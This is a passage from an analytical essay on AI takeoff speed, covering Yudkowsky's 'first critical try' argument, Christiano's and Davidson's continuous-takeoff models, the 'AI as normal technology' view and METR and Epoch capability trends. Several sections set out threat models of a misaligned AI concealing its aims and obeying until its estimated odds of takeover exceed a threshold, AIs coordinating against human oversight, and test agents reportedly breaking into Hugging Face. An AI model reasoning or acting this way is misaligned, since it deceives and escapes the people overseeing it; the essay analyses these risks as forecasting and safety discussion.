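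Christiano had written that before there is AI that is great at improving itself, there will be AI that is mediocre at it. Yudkowsky thought this was true but irrelevant. Self-improvement factors of 0.999 and 1.001 are both mediocre, but they lead to completely different outcomes. The mediocre stage might come a month or an hour before the great one.

The comparison with neutrons is closest here, but it doesn't settle how fast the loop would run. At a factor of 1.01, doubling takes about 70 generations. Neutrons can do that in a fraction of a second, but if each round of AI research took a month, 70 rounds would take nearly six years. The loop would be abrupt only if the factor were well above 1 or the rounds were very short. Yudkowsky expects AI to raise the factor and shorten the rounds, because it can copy itself, experiment on its own code and run much faster than a brain. Christiano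 expects AI to take over from human researchers at about the point where it matches their speed. After that, it might double the speed of research in a year, then again in six months, then in three.

On either account the capability curve could bend upwards without a break. Discoveries may also become harder to make as the easy ones run out, which isn't true of neutrons in a fresh pile, so whether the factor exceeds 1 has to be measured. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* observed that AI companies were already using AI heavily in their research without the sharp gain that Yudkowsky had predicted. One defender replied that people were still directing too much of the work for this to be a fair test.

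### The first critical try

Yudkowsky and Soares concede in the supplement that thresholds "don't matter all that much, in the end" to their main argument. It requires only that AI keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses us, whether quickly or slowly. But thresholds make the problem more urgent, because anyone who waits until AI is slightly better than people at everything may have very little time left.

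The thresholds they can do without are the ones in AI's own ability. Their argument still relies on a threshold in consequences, a point after which AI could win a conflict with humanity. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that this leaves people one "first critical try" at alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. He reasons as follows:

1. At some level of ability, an AI with the wrong goals could kill everyone.
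2. Nobody can learn from a failure above that level, because nobody survives it.
3. Developers therefore have to test their safety methods on AI below that level.
4. Conditions above it are different in ways that matter.
5. So the methods have to work the first time in conditions where nobody has tested them.

None of these steps mentions speed, and the argument would be the same if AI took fifty years to reach the dangerous level.

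The first step covers several abilities. An AI might be able to design molecular machines and pay somebody to assemble them, take over enough computers to build a smarter successor, or manipulate people as if they were machinery. An AI whose abilities develop unevenly could acquire these years apart. The argument still holds, since any one of them might be enough, but nobody can find the dangerous point by looking at a single curve of general ability.

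Most of the dispute is about the fourth step. Yudkowsky's main reason for it is that an AI's incentives change when it becomes able to win. In the 2021 exchange he compared an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing with one that can hide all of it. The first will behave well, because it expects people to catch it. The second can act. A simple calculation shows how a gradual change could have this effect. Suppose an AI gains $G$ if it takes over and loses $L$ if it tries and fails, and let $p$ be its chance of success. Trying is worthwhile when

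$$pG > (1-p)L, \qquad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

If failure would be nine times as bad for the AI as success would be good, the AI should obey perfectly until its chance of success passes 90%. That chance could rise gradually from 80% to 95% over several years, but the AI's behaviour would change only once, at 90%.

The same formula suggests when people might get a warning. An AI that expects its developers to replace it soon has little to lose by attempting a takeover. If it would lose only a ninth as much by failing as it would gain by succeeding, it should try whenever its chance of success is above 10%, and the first AI to do so would probably fail in public. AI systems may also misjudge their chances. A clean switch from obedience to takeover therefore requires an AI that is patient, judges its chances well and expects to keep its goals while it waits.

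Yudkowsky's other reason is that some problems, such as a system deliberately deceiving its developers, may not exist yet at safe levels of capability. He reasons that if deception appears about as early as the average problem, then about half of the problems will appear only after it does. Researchers could try to cause the later problems early, under safe conditions, but they would have to foresee all of them, reproduce them accurately and find solutions that still worked on a much more capable system.

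Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of the book, argues that the claim of a single try does depend on a jump. If progress is continuous, even if it is fast, people will have "more than one shot at the goal", because they can learn from each generation of AI, and the next will resemble it. She thinks the claim makes sense only if future AI is so different that we can learn nothing about it from studying today's models. She adds that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but that it has spent quite a while there.

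*Contra Collier on IABIED* answers with the example of an asteroid discovered too late for a second attempt at deflecting it. Engineers could use everything they know about spacecraft, but they would still have only one attempt. Similarly, people may learn something from an AI that tries to take over and fails, but that can't give them experience with an AI strong enough to succeed. Collier replied in a comment that she wasn't claiming gradual progress would definitely save us. She thought there was a strong argument that it might, and that the book hadn't dealt with that argument.

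The asteroid is a good answer on the narrow point, since rehearsals are not extra attempts. But the number of attempts matters much less if the rehearsals are close to the real event, and the argument gives no way to measure how close they are. Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* uses space probes to argue that the gap between rehearsal and reality is usually large. NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer after an eleven-month flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely cause was that fuel vapours had leaked past a valve and built up in the pipes. NASA had flown earlier probes, knew the relevant physics exactly, and could test on the ground, but no ground test had reproduced eleven months in space.

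The same essay describes Viking 1, which worked on the surface of Mars for six years before a faulty software update cut off contact. Yudkowsky accepts that engineers sometimes succeed at things they can't fully rehearse, and attributes this to how well they understand their machines. He argues that AI developers understand how their models work inside far less well, and that the step to superintelligence is much bigger than the step from a vacuum chamber to space. He also thinks an AI's intentions are especially hard to test, just as lending someone ten dollars can't show whether they would steal a billion. This is his best argument for the fourth step, and it would weaken if researchers could read a model's intentions directly instead of inferring them from its behaviour.

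Critics can also question the first step, because other AI systems will improve too, even though the argument is easiest to picture with one powerful AI in a world otherwise like today's. Companies and governments can use those other systems to watch for misbehaviour or to make computer networks harder to break into. The dangerous level would then rise as AI improved, and perhaps no single system would ever reach it.

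Yudkowsky and Soares's book imagines thousands of superhuman AIs around the world, all waiting until a change of strategy would succeed. *Irretrievability* adds that AIs able to bargain with one another would have no reason to include us in the deal, and that a plan to balance them against each other would also have to work the first time. This reply is strongest if the AIs share the same flaws, as they may if developers train them in similar ways. Otherwise the AIs would have to find one another and agree on a plan without any of them exposing the others, which is much harder than one AI keeping a secret. Balancing AIs against each other could make it much less likely that any one of them could win alone, but it would not rule out several of them winning together.

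## Two cases for gradual change

Two groups of writers expect AI to change the world without a sudden jump, but they agree on little else. Christiano and Tom Davidson, who studied the question for Open Philanthropy, think AI could remake the economy within a few years but will pass through intermediate stages. Christiano expects weaker AI to have made the world very strange before AGI arrives. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the change will take decades, because people and organisations adopt new technology slowly however fast it improves. They think a company could announce AGI without anyone needing to do anything differently.

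### Christiano's test

In 2018 Christiano proposed a way to tell a "slow" takeoff from a fast one by the growth of world output. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, whereas at the roughly normal rate of 3%, output takes 23 years to double. Growth in Christiano's slow takeoff would therefore be several times faster than any the world economy has had so far. He calls it slow only by contrast with growth that jumps from 3% a year to thousands of per cent without a period at around 30%.

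Economic history mostly fits this pattern. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* looks for times when output doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It finds one between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, though the records for that period are sparse. By this test, the industrial revolution was a slow takeoff.

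Christiano expects the pattern to hold because a worse version of something is easier to build, and a somewhat worse AGI would have almost as big an effect. AI that can make output grow by 50% a year should come before AI that can make it grow by 100%. He thinks the gap will probably be years, rather than months or decades.

AI Impacts argues that software is no exception, even though a company that builds one AGI can copy it onto a huge number of computers almost at once, because copying can enlarge an existing jump but not create one. A new audio player can also spread to millions of machines, but each copy replaces a player that was only slightly worse, and people who already have a decent one are in no hurry to switch.

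This argument works only if the worse version is useful and people have time to use it. Christiano accepts that nuclear weapons are the biggest exception in history. A bomb with too little uranium to sustain a chain reaction produces no nuclear explosion. He says he would be persuaded if the arguments for a jump in AI were anywhere near as strong as the arguments for one in explosives. He also thinks people could put a cruder AGI to work faster than ordinary software, though more slowly than the finished AGI.

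Yudkowsky objects that the test doesn't cover the outcome he expects, in which growth stays at about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. Output would then never double in a year, so the test couldn't classify the takeoff as slow or fast. The test is also harder to pass if powerful AI comes soon, since a four-year doubling requires AI to be in wide use for much of those four years. Someone who expects perfectly smooth progress to superintelligence by 2029 would probably have to call it a fast takeoff.

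### Davidson's model

Davidson published a draft report in January 2023 that put numbers on the continuous view. He started from Cotra's biological anchors and made two large changes. First, better hardware and algorithms in his model come from research spending, which rises as AI becomes more valuable. Second, AI takes over part of that research before it can do all of it.

His measure of takeoff is the time from AI that could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by their value in 2022, to AI that could do all of them. To estimate it, he needed to know how much harder the second kind of AI is to train. He measured this in "effective compute", which is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. His best guess was that the second AI needs 10,000 times as much as the first. If $g$ is the factor by which effective compute grows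 each year, then

$$\text{takeoff in years} = \frac{\log 10{,}000}{\log g}$$

Davidson expected $g$ to be more than 5 and thought it could be as high as 100. The takeoff lasts 5.7 years if $g$ is 5 and two years if it is 100. His median estimate of about three years corresponds to growth of roughly 22-fold a year.

Such fast growth would come partly from more investment. AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks might add $10 trillion a year to world output, so investors would have good reason to spend more than the roughly $100 billion a year that was going to hardware research and the $20 billion going to AI software research. AI would also do some of the research. Davidson guessed that automating 20% of the tasks in AI research would make it about 1.3 times as fast, and automating 40% would make it 1.8 times as fast. In his simulations, this automation shortened takeoff by a factor of about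 2.5.

He gave probabilities on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2100. They depend a good deal on how much computation it takes to train AGI, which he put at 10³⁶ operations using 2020 algorithms:

| Takeoff takes less than | Davidson's best guess | If AGI needs only about 10³¹ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 40% |
| 3 years | 50% | 70% |
| 10 years | 80% | 90% |

Davidson said these numbers were not robust, and the 10,000-fold gap is an especially uncertain input. A human brain has about three times as many synapses as a chimpanzee's, and making a model three times as large takes roughly ten times as much training compute. If no chimpanzee could ever do 20% of our work, the gap might be only tenfold. But machines may have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, when most worked in agriculture, without coming close to doing the rest. AI could likewise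 do a fifth of today's tasks using methods that would not bring it close to doing the rest.

The model's dates have turned out to be too late. In its typical run, investors recognized the value of AI in about 2034. But a model can still be useful for estimating how long takeoff lasts even if it is wrong about when takeoff starts. Davidson gave a 15% chance that takeoff would last less than a year, even without any jumps.

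Davidson separates takeoff in capability from takeoff in impact. The three years refer to what AI *could* do. If developers succeed in making AI that does what they intend, he expects about ten years to pass between its use in 20% of economic tasks and its use in more than 95%, because firms take time to reorganise, workers resist, and people hesitate to hand over decisions. The delay should be much shorter in AI research. If developers fail, takeoff in impact could be faster than takeoff in capability, since AI systems that had acted only with permission might start acting without it. He estimated about a 15% chance that AI could disempower humanity before it was adding even $3 trillion a year to the economy.

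### Jumps in past technologies

Christiano and Davidson treat continuous progress as the normal case. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, has the fullest evidence for this. It covers the 38 trends in Grace's survey, which come from 21 case studies. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump worth ten years of earlier progress, and fifteen had one worth a hundred. But only twelve had a robust hundred-year jump, and ten events produced all of those jumps.

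The researchers treat 12 out of 38, or 32%, as a loose upper bound because they deliberately chose technologies that looked likely to have jumped. About 1.4% of new data points were large, robust jumps. A separate count, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, finds a "big" discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author guesses that about a third of those 12, or 8% of the 50, would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard.

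Several famous inventions caused little or no sudden jump in progress. Penicillin didn't cause even a ten-year jump in the decline of American deaths from syphilis, and Eli Whitney's cotton gin caused a jump of 10 to 25 years. European book production grew faster after the printing press, with its doubling time falling from 104 years to 43. Neither of the two AI cases contains a ten-year jump. One is computer chess from 1984 to 2018. The other is AlexNet, the 2012 network that made neural networks popular for recognising images, though it could be compared with only two earlier years of competition results.

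Nuclear weapons are among the clearest jumps in the survey. They increased the energy released per kilogram of explosive by as much as about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate would have. The evidence on energy per dollar is weak, but it doesn't clearly show any progress. A forecaster tracking only the cost of explosives would have missed the most important change in the history of explosives.

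So the survey is only partly reassuring. It suggests that a huge jump in any one chosen measure of AI is unlikely, but people care about many measures. AI Impacts found about one large, robust jump per thousand years in the average trend, so someone watching a hundred unrelated measures could expect one about every ten years. Also, most of the arguments for thresholds in the previous section don't require a jump in a measure.

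### Output as a measure

Kokotajlo objects to using economic output to define takeoff, whatever the shape of the curve. Faster growth and the point of no return are both effects of better AI, each with its own delay, and growth may not come first. His example is European conquest. By 1700 European empires ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and it was hard for anyone else to reverse this. The usual date for the start of the industrial revolution is 1760, and world growth didn't pick up much until about 1850. Commenters disputed whether growth was still ordinary in 1700. Kokotajlo answered that he had picked that year because it was when growth might first have seemed to be taking off, and that the point of no return had already passed by then.

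Kokotajlo also imagines two ways the test could misclassify a takeoff. If new products take several years to spread, the world could see years of obvious AI progress and public alarm while output barely changed, and then growth could go from 3% to 300%. This would count as fast under the test. In the opposite case, a government project suddenly produces an AGI that costs $10,000 an hour to run. It is clever enough to outmanoeuvre its opponents but too expensive to transform the economy, so output speeds up gradually and the takeoff counts as slow. He would rather ask whether there are warnings, how many groups have powerful AI, and how well people understand the risk. These questions are closer to what matters, but much harder to settle with statistics.

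Christiano still expects growth to speed up first. He thinks AI products will have such short development cycles that companies can deploy one generation widely in the months or years before a much better one appears.

A simple calculation raises a different problem with the test. Suppose AI can replace people perfectly, human output stays at 100, and AI output triples every year:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the past year |
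|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Output first doubles within a year between years 4 and 5. It grew by a factor of 1.98 over the four years before that, and adding 3% annual growth in human output raises this to about 2.2. The takeoff therefore barely counts as slow, even though within five years the economy went from ordinary growth to doubling in a single year.

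If AI output multiplies by $g$ each year, the first one-year doubling starts when AI output $A$ satisfies

$$100 + gA = 2(100 + A), \qquad \text{so} \quad A = \frac{100}{g-2}$$

If AI output grows fourfold a year ($g = 4$), the first one-year doubling of total output starts when AI produces half as much as people do. Total output has grown by about 50% in the previous four years, so the takeoff counts as fast. At $g = 2.5$, total output nearly triples in those four years, so the takeoff is clearly slow. All three curves are smooth, and whether a takeoff counts as fast or slow depends on whether AI output grows by more or less than about threefold a year.

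Christiano worked through the threefold case and raised his probability of a fast takeoff, by his own test, from 30% to between 40 and 50%. Most of that probability was for cases close to the boundary, and his probability of a very abrupt leap fell below 10%. He also noted that AI and people are more productive together than a simple sum implies, so tasks that still need people hold back total output and slow takeoff. He and the second group disagree mainly about how large this effect is.

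### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They divide the path from research to impact into four stages. Researchers invent methods such as language models, companies turn them into products, people and firms decide to use the products, and workplaces, laws and habits change to suit them. They think each stage has its own speed limit and that the last stages take decades.

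Electric power is the usual example. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) notes that factories took about forty years to electrify. Owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came from redesigning the whole building and the work in it around many small motors.

The argument doesn't require AI progress to slow down. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they were puzzled when interest in their essay surged after people found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing. They argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, which gives society many chances to shape them, and that one weak or strong model makes little difference to this.

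Their follow-up, *AGI is not a milestone*, applies this to AGI by contrasting it with the atomic bomb. The bomb was a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project because its explosion was unmistakable and its effects were immediate. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AGI has neither property.

They find that every kind of AGI definition fails as a marker. OpenAI's 2018 definition, systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", describes the state of the world more than the machine. Even a very capable AI can't outperform a medical researcher if nobody lets it run experiments on patients. Definitions based on humanlike understanding depend on internal processes that are hard to observe. Definitions based on benchmarks encourage companies to build systems that pass the benchmarks. When OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, some commentators called it AGI and others saw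 only a marginal improvement.

Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability from power. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has defined "powerful AI" to include proving unsolved theorems, ordering materials and directing experiments. Proving theorems is something a model can do, but ordering materials and directing experiments depend on what people connect it to and allow. If people control that access, no level of capability is enough by itself to make them lose control of the world. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to want oversight for business reasons, as with self-driving cars, and they want regulation to strengthen those reasons.

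The case against AGI as a marker is good, but it doesn't show that there is no threshold. An AI could become able to run AI research unaided whether or not anyone called it AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor deny in the essay's subtitle that any "capability threshold" will lead to sudden impacts, but they are more careful in the text. There they allow that they could be wrong about self-improvement and that it might bring "some discontinuities in impact", and they recommend building early-warning systems for it.

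The distinction between capability and power is also weaker if an AI can take access that nobody gave it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that better security would have stopped the agents. But then safety depends on people improving the environment's design as AI gets better at escaping it, which is still a race between capabilities.

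### Is adoption still slow?

Critics of the forecast that change will take decades often point out that people started using chatbots much faster than factories adopted electric motors. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan replies that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. The number of users is a poor measure of how far work has changed, because it includes people who ask a chatbot for a recipe once a month.

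By 2026 software engineering had become a harder case for him, because programmers had adopted AI agents unusually quickly. Narayanan's keynote treats it as an early indicator for other jobs. He argues that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the work. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing it, fitting it into customers' systems and taking responsibility for it. If AI makes that third ten times as fast, the whole job takes

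$$\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{10} = 0.7$$

of the time it used to, so engineers become about 1.4 times as productive, not ten times. This holds only while AI leaves the other two thirds alone. Narayanan thinks those parts are if anything growing.

He also reports that reliability has lagged behind ability. An agent that scores 70% on a benchmark might do the same 70% of tasks correctly every time, so a firm could safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably on any task three times in ten, which would make it almost useless for unsupervised work. Most benchmarks would give both agents the same score. Narayanan's team found that over about two years of new models, accuracy rose dramatically but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

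Other observers in late 2026 also saw little change outside a few professions. In *When will average people feel AI’s impact?* (2026), Lambert calls AI "a rounding error in everyday life" and thinks the revolution could take a century. Lee Vinsel told a meeting of historians that people were taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable" (*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, 2026). These accounts are decent evidence about the present, but Christiano and Davidson would also expect everyday life to look fairly ordinary until shortly before takeoff.

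A more serious objection is that slow adoption elsewhere may not matter if AI companies adopt their own products quickly. An AI company can use a model to write its own code without first persuading hospitals or regulators. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts AI 2027, where superintelligence emerges mostly inside a laboratory, with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that inventors depend on what they learn from real use. Narayanan accepts that self-improvement may be achievable in a laboratory. He denies that it would automatically produce humanlike AI, an economic transformation or superintelligence, since a new medicine would still need trials lasting 10 to 15 years.

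theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that the whole dispute comes down to whether AI will eventually do everything people can do, including managing other AIs. Developers can already pay people to record themselves doing a task and train on the recordings. This matters because most of the bottlenecks are themselves work. Somebody has to redesign the factory, write the new software and train the staff, and in the past that somebody was always a person. An AI that could do all of this would shorten the delays as well as the original task. It still couldn't make voters trust it or make a two-year drug trial finish in a week.

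*AI is Not Normal Technology*, another reply from 2026, accepts that diffusion may be slow but argues that the original essay understates how much superintelligent AI would change things. Narayanan has since added a condition to his forecast, saying in the keynote that his framework holds "unless and until" something like self-improvement makes the future unlike the past.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take self-improvement seriously enough to plan regular tests for it. In the first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had written. They also call bottlenecks only the starting point. If drug trials are slow, they want to know whether simulations or different regulations could speed them up. I think this is the right attitude, but it weakens "decades" as a prediction. If institutions can remove delays, and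 AI can help them, the forty years that factories needed are a weak guide to how long AI will take.

Davidson draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same delays. A job's tasks depend on each other, so AI that can do a fifth of them often saves little until the firm reorganises, which usually takes decades. If AI goes from doing a fifth of tasks to doing all of them in three years, firms won't have time to reorganise around partial automation. Many might wait and then replace the whole job at once. Slow adaptation would then hold back AI's early effects and make the later ones arrive close together.

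### What each side expects to see

Cotra, in *Not all short timelines are created equal*, suspects that many people who aren't worried about AI have come to expect AGI soon, followed by a very slow takeoff. She proposes asking how fast physical technology will advance once AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers. Many sceptics expect it to advance only modestly faster than it did under humans, or expect AI merely to prevent a slowdown. Even people who predict a "slow" takeoff expect technology to become unrecognisable within a few years.

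| What to watch | Continuous but fast (Christiano, Davidson) | Slow adoption (Narayanan, Kapoor) |
|---|---|---|
| AI capability | Rises faster as AI does more of the research | Keeps rising quickly, but reliability and open-ended work lag behind |
| AI's share of economic work | Could go from 20% of tasks to all of them in about three years; actual use takes longer | Spreads over decades, at very different speeds in different industries |
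| World output | Grows by around 20% a year for several years before it first doubles in one | No sudden acceleration; any long-term gain depends on removing bottlenecks |
| The first AGI | Arrives in a world that weaker AI has already transformed | Nobody can date it except in hindsight, and little changes when a company announces it |

World output will be slow to show which side is right. In the example where AI output triples every year, AI adds 2% to the economy in the first year and 7% in the second, and three years later the economy is doubling annually. The growth rate of AI companies' revenue and the share of AI research done by AI should show a difference earlier. So should the time firms take to hand over whole jobs once a model can do them reliably, which Davidson and Narayanan disagree about most directly.

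## Whether measured AI progress has been smooth

Faster AI progress may show up in economic growth later than in most other places, so researchers test the models themselves. They now have several years of data on the length of tasks models can complete, their scores across many benchmarks, and how well they predict text. Each measure has improved fairly steadily for long stretches. Each has also sped up at least once since 2023, but not all at the same time.

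### Time horizons

The best-known curve comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who average about five years' experience, to complete tasks as quickly as they can. For most tasks, the geometric mean of their successful times gives the task's length. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and gives the model's chance of success at each length of task:

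$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a person, and $\beta$ controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$ the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. If $h$ is two hours and $\beta$ is 1, the model has an 89% chance at a 15-minute task, 50% at a two-hour task and 20% at an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon is half an hour.

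The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, not by how long the model runs. Models usually finish several times faster than people do. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours by METR's original estimate. Of the tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR hires start each task without background on the project, as a new employee would, so someone who already knew the project might do a "two-hour" task much faster.

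METR's first results, from March 2025, had the horizon of the best models doubling about every seven months. Later estimates are shorter:

| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, March 2025 | 2019 to 2025 | about 7 months | 3.6-fold |
| Revision, January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Revision, January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
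| Update, November 2026 | recent models | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

Some of the difference comes from a change in the tasks. METR's January revision, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228. On the old set the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, and the new tasks shortened it by about a fifth. The measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR's interval for the new doubling time is 107 to 161 days. The long-run doubling time of seven months is well outside that interval, so progress since 2023 has probably been faster than the long-run rate, though the exact rate depends on which tasks METR chose.

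By early 2026 the tests were becoming too easy for the models. The revised set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. Ajeya Cotra, who built the biological-anchors forecast, had joined METR by then. Her *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

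The November update, published as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

Cotra's forecast shows how surprising this was. In January, she calculated that the old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Allowing for some acceleration, she made 24 hours her median and put a 20% chance on more than about 40. If a working week means 40 hours, the best models were a little over one doubling ahead of the old trend, which is seven or eight months of progress at the old rate. That is a substantial error for a one-year forecast, but far below the ten years that AI Impacts requires before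 it records a discontinuity.

The doubling time seems to be more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times and for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time were too long by the same factor, every horizon would be too, and the growth rate would stay the same. An error that grew with the length of the task would change the growth rate. This could have happened if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

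Progress was less impressive on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's new tests. In one, models designed new evaluations for AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Reinforcement learning is probably part of the reason, since it needs something to reward, and a good choice of research direction is hard to reward when its results may take a year to appear.

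### One scale from many benchmarks

A single benchmark is a poor guide to the shape of progress, because its score has a floor and a ceiling. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the history of MMLU, a multiple-choice test from 2020 on which guessing earns 25%. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4%, GPT-4o 88.7% and GPT-4.1 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. MMLU scores rose slowly at first, then leapt, then levelled off because of the test's ceiling.

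The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this by joining many benchmarks together. It uses item response theory, a method psychologists developed for exams in which different people answer different questions. For a companion index of mathematics questions, Epoch AI gives the basic model as

$$P(\text{model } i \text{ answers question } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty and $a_j$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If $a_j$ is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. One unit more ability gives it 73%, and two units give it 88%. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an explanatory page on the method, points out, this allows researchers to score a model from any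 subset of the benchmarks. When models outgrow one test, a harder one can take over without interrupting the curve.

Epoch AI scores models on a scale that, by convention, puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The record score rose from 150 in August 2025 to 158.6 in March 2026, in five steps. The largest step was 2.8 points, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro overtook GPT-5 Pro. That is about ten weeks of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year, and it came six weeks after the previous record. Most of the scores are uncertain by around two points, so the individual steps mean very little.

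### Eight curves on four measures

Many curves look reasonable when drawn through a few years of data, so in April 2026 Epoch AI compared eight shapes by how well they predicted later results. The researchers fitted each curve to the data up to some date, checked its predictions for the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated this. They tested the curves on ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the mathematics index, and an index based on a coding benchmark, WeirdML V2.

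The shapes ranged from one straight line, meaning a constant rate of progress, to a hyperbola:

$$y = a + \frac{b}{t_0 - t}$$

Like Roodman's curve for world output, it reaches infinity at a finite date, $t_0$. Quadratic, exponential and other curves came between these two, as did two forms of broken line.

The broken line that did best across ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index uses one straight line for older models and another for reasoning models. The reasoning models start with a one-off jump and then improve two to three times as fast as the older ones. Reasoning may not be the whole cause, because companies also began using more computing power for each answer and more reinforcement learning within the same few months.

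On WeirdML V2, a single straight line fitted best and progress didn't speed up. This benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions companies have been training for. The data covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a change in trend. But the difference between WeirdML V2 and the three measures that sped up fits the November results on judgment. Those three depend heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

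The hyperbola didn't predict best, but the results don't rule it out. On any single measure, several of the other accelerating curves also predicted well. They are hard to tell apart because their slopes increase by similar amounts. The slope of a hyperbola is $b/(t_0 - t)^2$, so if the curve reaches infinity in 2030, its slope in 2026 is $(7/4)^2 \approx 3.1$ times its slope in 2023. The broken line's slope increases by a similar factor, but all at once. METR found in its original paper that an exponential fitted time horizons much better than a hyperbola, but the data ended in March 2025, soon after the first reasoning models appeared.

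The date of the break is also uncertain. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that growth in ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024 and growth in METR's horizon by 40% in October. OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September, so reasoning models could not have caused a break in April. But with so few record-setting models, the April estimate could easily be wrong by five months.

The trend is less regular when companies are measured separately. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist splits ECI by company. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's sped up similarly in late 2025. The industry's top score comes from whichever company is ahead, so the industry trend followed OpenAI's curve for a while and Anthropic's later. On this reading, each company sped up once, when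 it began large-scale reinforcement learning, rather than the whole industry doubling its pace twice.

This also suggests why the combined curve looks so regular. When one company stalls, another may take the record, so the curve doesn't show the stall. Even for one company, the shape depends on which models go into the fit. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart of Anthropic's scores from METR's assessment of the company. A jump alone doesn't fit the points, but a jump at the Mythos models combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep fits quite well. This fit implies a smaller lasting acceleration than a line with no jump.

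### The break in pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's measurements of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026). They form the least smooth of the main curves of AI progress. Pachocki argues that most methods in modern AI draw on intelligence that comes from training a very good predictor of data. If he is right, the quality of the predictor is a more basic measure than any benchmark.

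A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For $N$ tokens of text that it hasn't seen before, the loss is

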